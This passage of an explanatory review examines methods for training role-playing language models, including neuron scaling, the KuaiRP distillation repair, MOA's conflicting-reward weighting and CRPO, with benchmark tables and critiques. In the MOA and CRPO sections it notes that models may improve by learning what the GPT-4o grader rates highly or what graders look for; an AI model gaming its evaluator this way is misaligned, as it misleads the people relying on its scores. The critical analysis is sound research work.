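| Role style | 97.00 | 94.50 | −10 of 400 |
| Multi-turn instructions | 90.50 | 92.00 | +6 of 400 |
| Nested instructions | 79.11 | 79.75 | +1 of 158 |
| Prioritised instructions | 83.33 | 73.81 | −4 of 42 |

The researchers describe the improvements as consistent, but two of the five scores fell. They also acknowledge that the adjustment may harm other abilities. Six extra passes out of 400 could easily be due to chance. Because they used the test questions to choose the neurons, the result is weak evidence that the adjustment would help on new questions.

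A more basic doubt is whether the adjustment did anything. They trained the models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so 0.999999 rounds to 1. If they also ran the models in that format, the adjustment may have had no effect, and the changes would have come from the judge or from small variations between runs. At higher precision, an adjustment of one part in a million could still change an occasional word, but it's hard to see why it would improve one skill in particular. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen neurons would have been a useful control.

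### Teaching the original model again

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) reports a much larger loss and a more convincing repair. After the lab trained Qwen3-8B to play characters from the world of one novel, the model's overall accuracy on a test of using software tools fell from 24.8% to 12.5%. It could still make a single tool call but almost never managed several at once.

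After training, the model's score for recognising that none of the available tools suited a request fell from 79.7% to 9.0%, while its score for refusing adversarial prompts rose from 42.5 to 73.5 out of 100. Training can therefore make a model better at declining one kind of request and much worse at declining another.

To repair the damage, the lab started again from the original Qwen3-8B and trained it with the role-playing model as its teacher. The original model wrote replies, and training shifted its word choices towards those the teacher would have made. Overall tool use returned to 24.8%, and the score for recognising unsuitable tools was 81.6%. Character consistency was 92.1, compared with 90.6 for the teacher, and knowledge of the novel's world was 32.9, compared with 34.3.

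The lab tested safety refusals, not refusals based on what a character could know. But researchers could try the same approach with RoleMRC, using Llama Instruct as the student. This seems more promising than adjusting neurons.

### Three rewards that pull against each other

SFT and DPO use fixed example replies, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own and a reward determines which ones training makes more likely. One common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

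Liao and colleagues designed MOA for cases where rewards conflict. They use separate rewards for basic dialogue (such as understanding the user), the persona's knowledge, and style. A long reply full of bullet points might score well on knowledge but sound nothing like the character.

Each of the three replies in their example fails on one reward. The table treats the first reward as dialogue and adds invented weights in the last column.

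| Reply | Dialogue | Knowledge | Style | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the training treats all three replies alike. If they were the whole group, the model would learn nothing from them, because none is above average. MOA instead favours one reward at each step. It fits a straight line to each reward's recent averages and uses it to predict the next one. If the line for dialogue predicts 0.60 and the actual average is 0.70, dialogue has a surplus u of 0.10. The reward with the largest surplus becomes the favoured one, and the surpluses determine the weights:

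weight of reward d = e^(βu_d) / (e^(βu₁) + e^(βu₂) + e^(βu₃))

The number β sets how strongly the surpluses affect the weights. If dialogue is the favoured reward, the average total with the weights in the table is 0.67. Training then encourages A and B and discourages C, which failed on dialogue.

In a weak group, C could still score above average. Suppose three more replies score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on dialogue and zero on everything else. Their totals are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which lowers the group's average to 0.48, so training would encourage C, whose total is 0.5. To prevent this, MOA uses only the largest set of replies in which a higher score on the favoured reward always comes with a higher total. Here that set is every reply except C, so C has no influence on this step.

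MOA favours the reward that is rising fastest, not the one on which the model does worst, so it could neglect a difficult skill, such as respecting a knowledge limit, for a long time. Liao and colleagues prove that their weights produce faster improvement than equal ones, but the proof assumes that improving one reward leaves the others unaffected, and they developed MOA because that often isn't true.

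### What MOA improved

Training began with SFT on about 310,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 20,000, half of them from RoleMRC. During MOA training, the model wrote out its thoughts before each reply, and GPT-4o supplied one reply in each group of 16. The table gives the RoleMRC scores for Qwen3-8B. The third column shows scores for training with the written thoughts and GPT-4o's replies but without the method for handling conflicting rewards.

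| Part of the test | SFT | Ordinary GRPO | MOA without conflict handling | Full MOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Role style | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Multi-turn instructions | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Nested instructions | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Prioritised instructions | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

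The paper puts MOA's average of 0.75 about 21% above GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o's average corrected to 0.59, the lead is about 26%.

Most of the improvement over GRPO came from the written thoughts and GPT-4o's replies. Handling the conflicts added 0.04 to the average but nothing to the knowledge score. The results were less balanced on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Compared with SFT, MOA raised that model's knowledge score only from 0.51 to 0.53, while its multi-turn score fell from 0.68 to 0.58 and its topic-ban score from 0.95 to 0.81. Its average still rose from 0.61 to 0.71 because its style score rose from 0.35 to 0.99.

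The rewards conflict in practice. When Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the style reward alone, its topic-ban score was 0.35, compared with 0.88 after SFT. This isn't very surprising, since a reward for a vivid voice gives the model no credit for declining questions. Training on the knowledge reward alone gave the best knowledge score, 0.71, but left the topic-ban score at 0.72.

The scores also depend heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote RoleMRC's example replies, supplied sample replies during MOA's training, assigned the rewards and graded the test. The model may therefore have improved partly by learning to write replies that GPT-4o rates highly. When Qwen3-Max replaced GPT-4o for the rewards and sample replies, the average on PersonaGym fell only from 4.75 to 4.69, still above the 4.58 after SFT. That is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4o presumably still graded the replies, and the paper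 gives no RoleMRC scores for this version. Human readers who hadn't seen the reward prompts could grade a sample of the RoleMRC replies to check.

### Training on limits in 2026

In CRPO, Tang and colleagues handle conflicting rewards differently. They compare a reply's task reward with those of other replies in the group, but compare its style reward with the same character's past average. Each group also includes a reply written without the role, as an example of what to avoid. The rewards build on those introduced a few months earlier in *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One requires the model to name what it should focus on, such as memory or the character's worldview, before it replies.

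With only 650 training examples from CharacterBench, CRPO raised Qwen3-8B's boundary consistency from 3.76 to 4.31, close to Claude 4 Opus at 4.40. Ordinary GRPO reached 4.13 and SFT 3.93. Keeping the two rewards separate seems to matter, because the score fell to 4.07 when they were not separated.

This is a larger gain on knowledge limits than the RoleMRC models showed, but CRPO's training examples came from the same benchmark as its test. The things the model learns to name also correspond to CharacterBench's grading categories, so the training partly teaches it what the graders will look for. Tang and colleagues also tested on a separate benchmark, SocialBench, where the average rose from 0.769 to 0.802. But SocialBench covers skills such as remembering a conversation and detecting sarcasm, and doesn't measure whether a character declines questions about things it couldn't know.

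The questions from *Staying In Character* would be a good next test for CRPO's model, because they would show whether training had only made the model more reluctant to answer.
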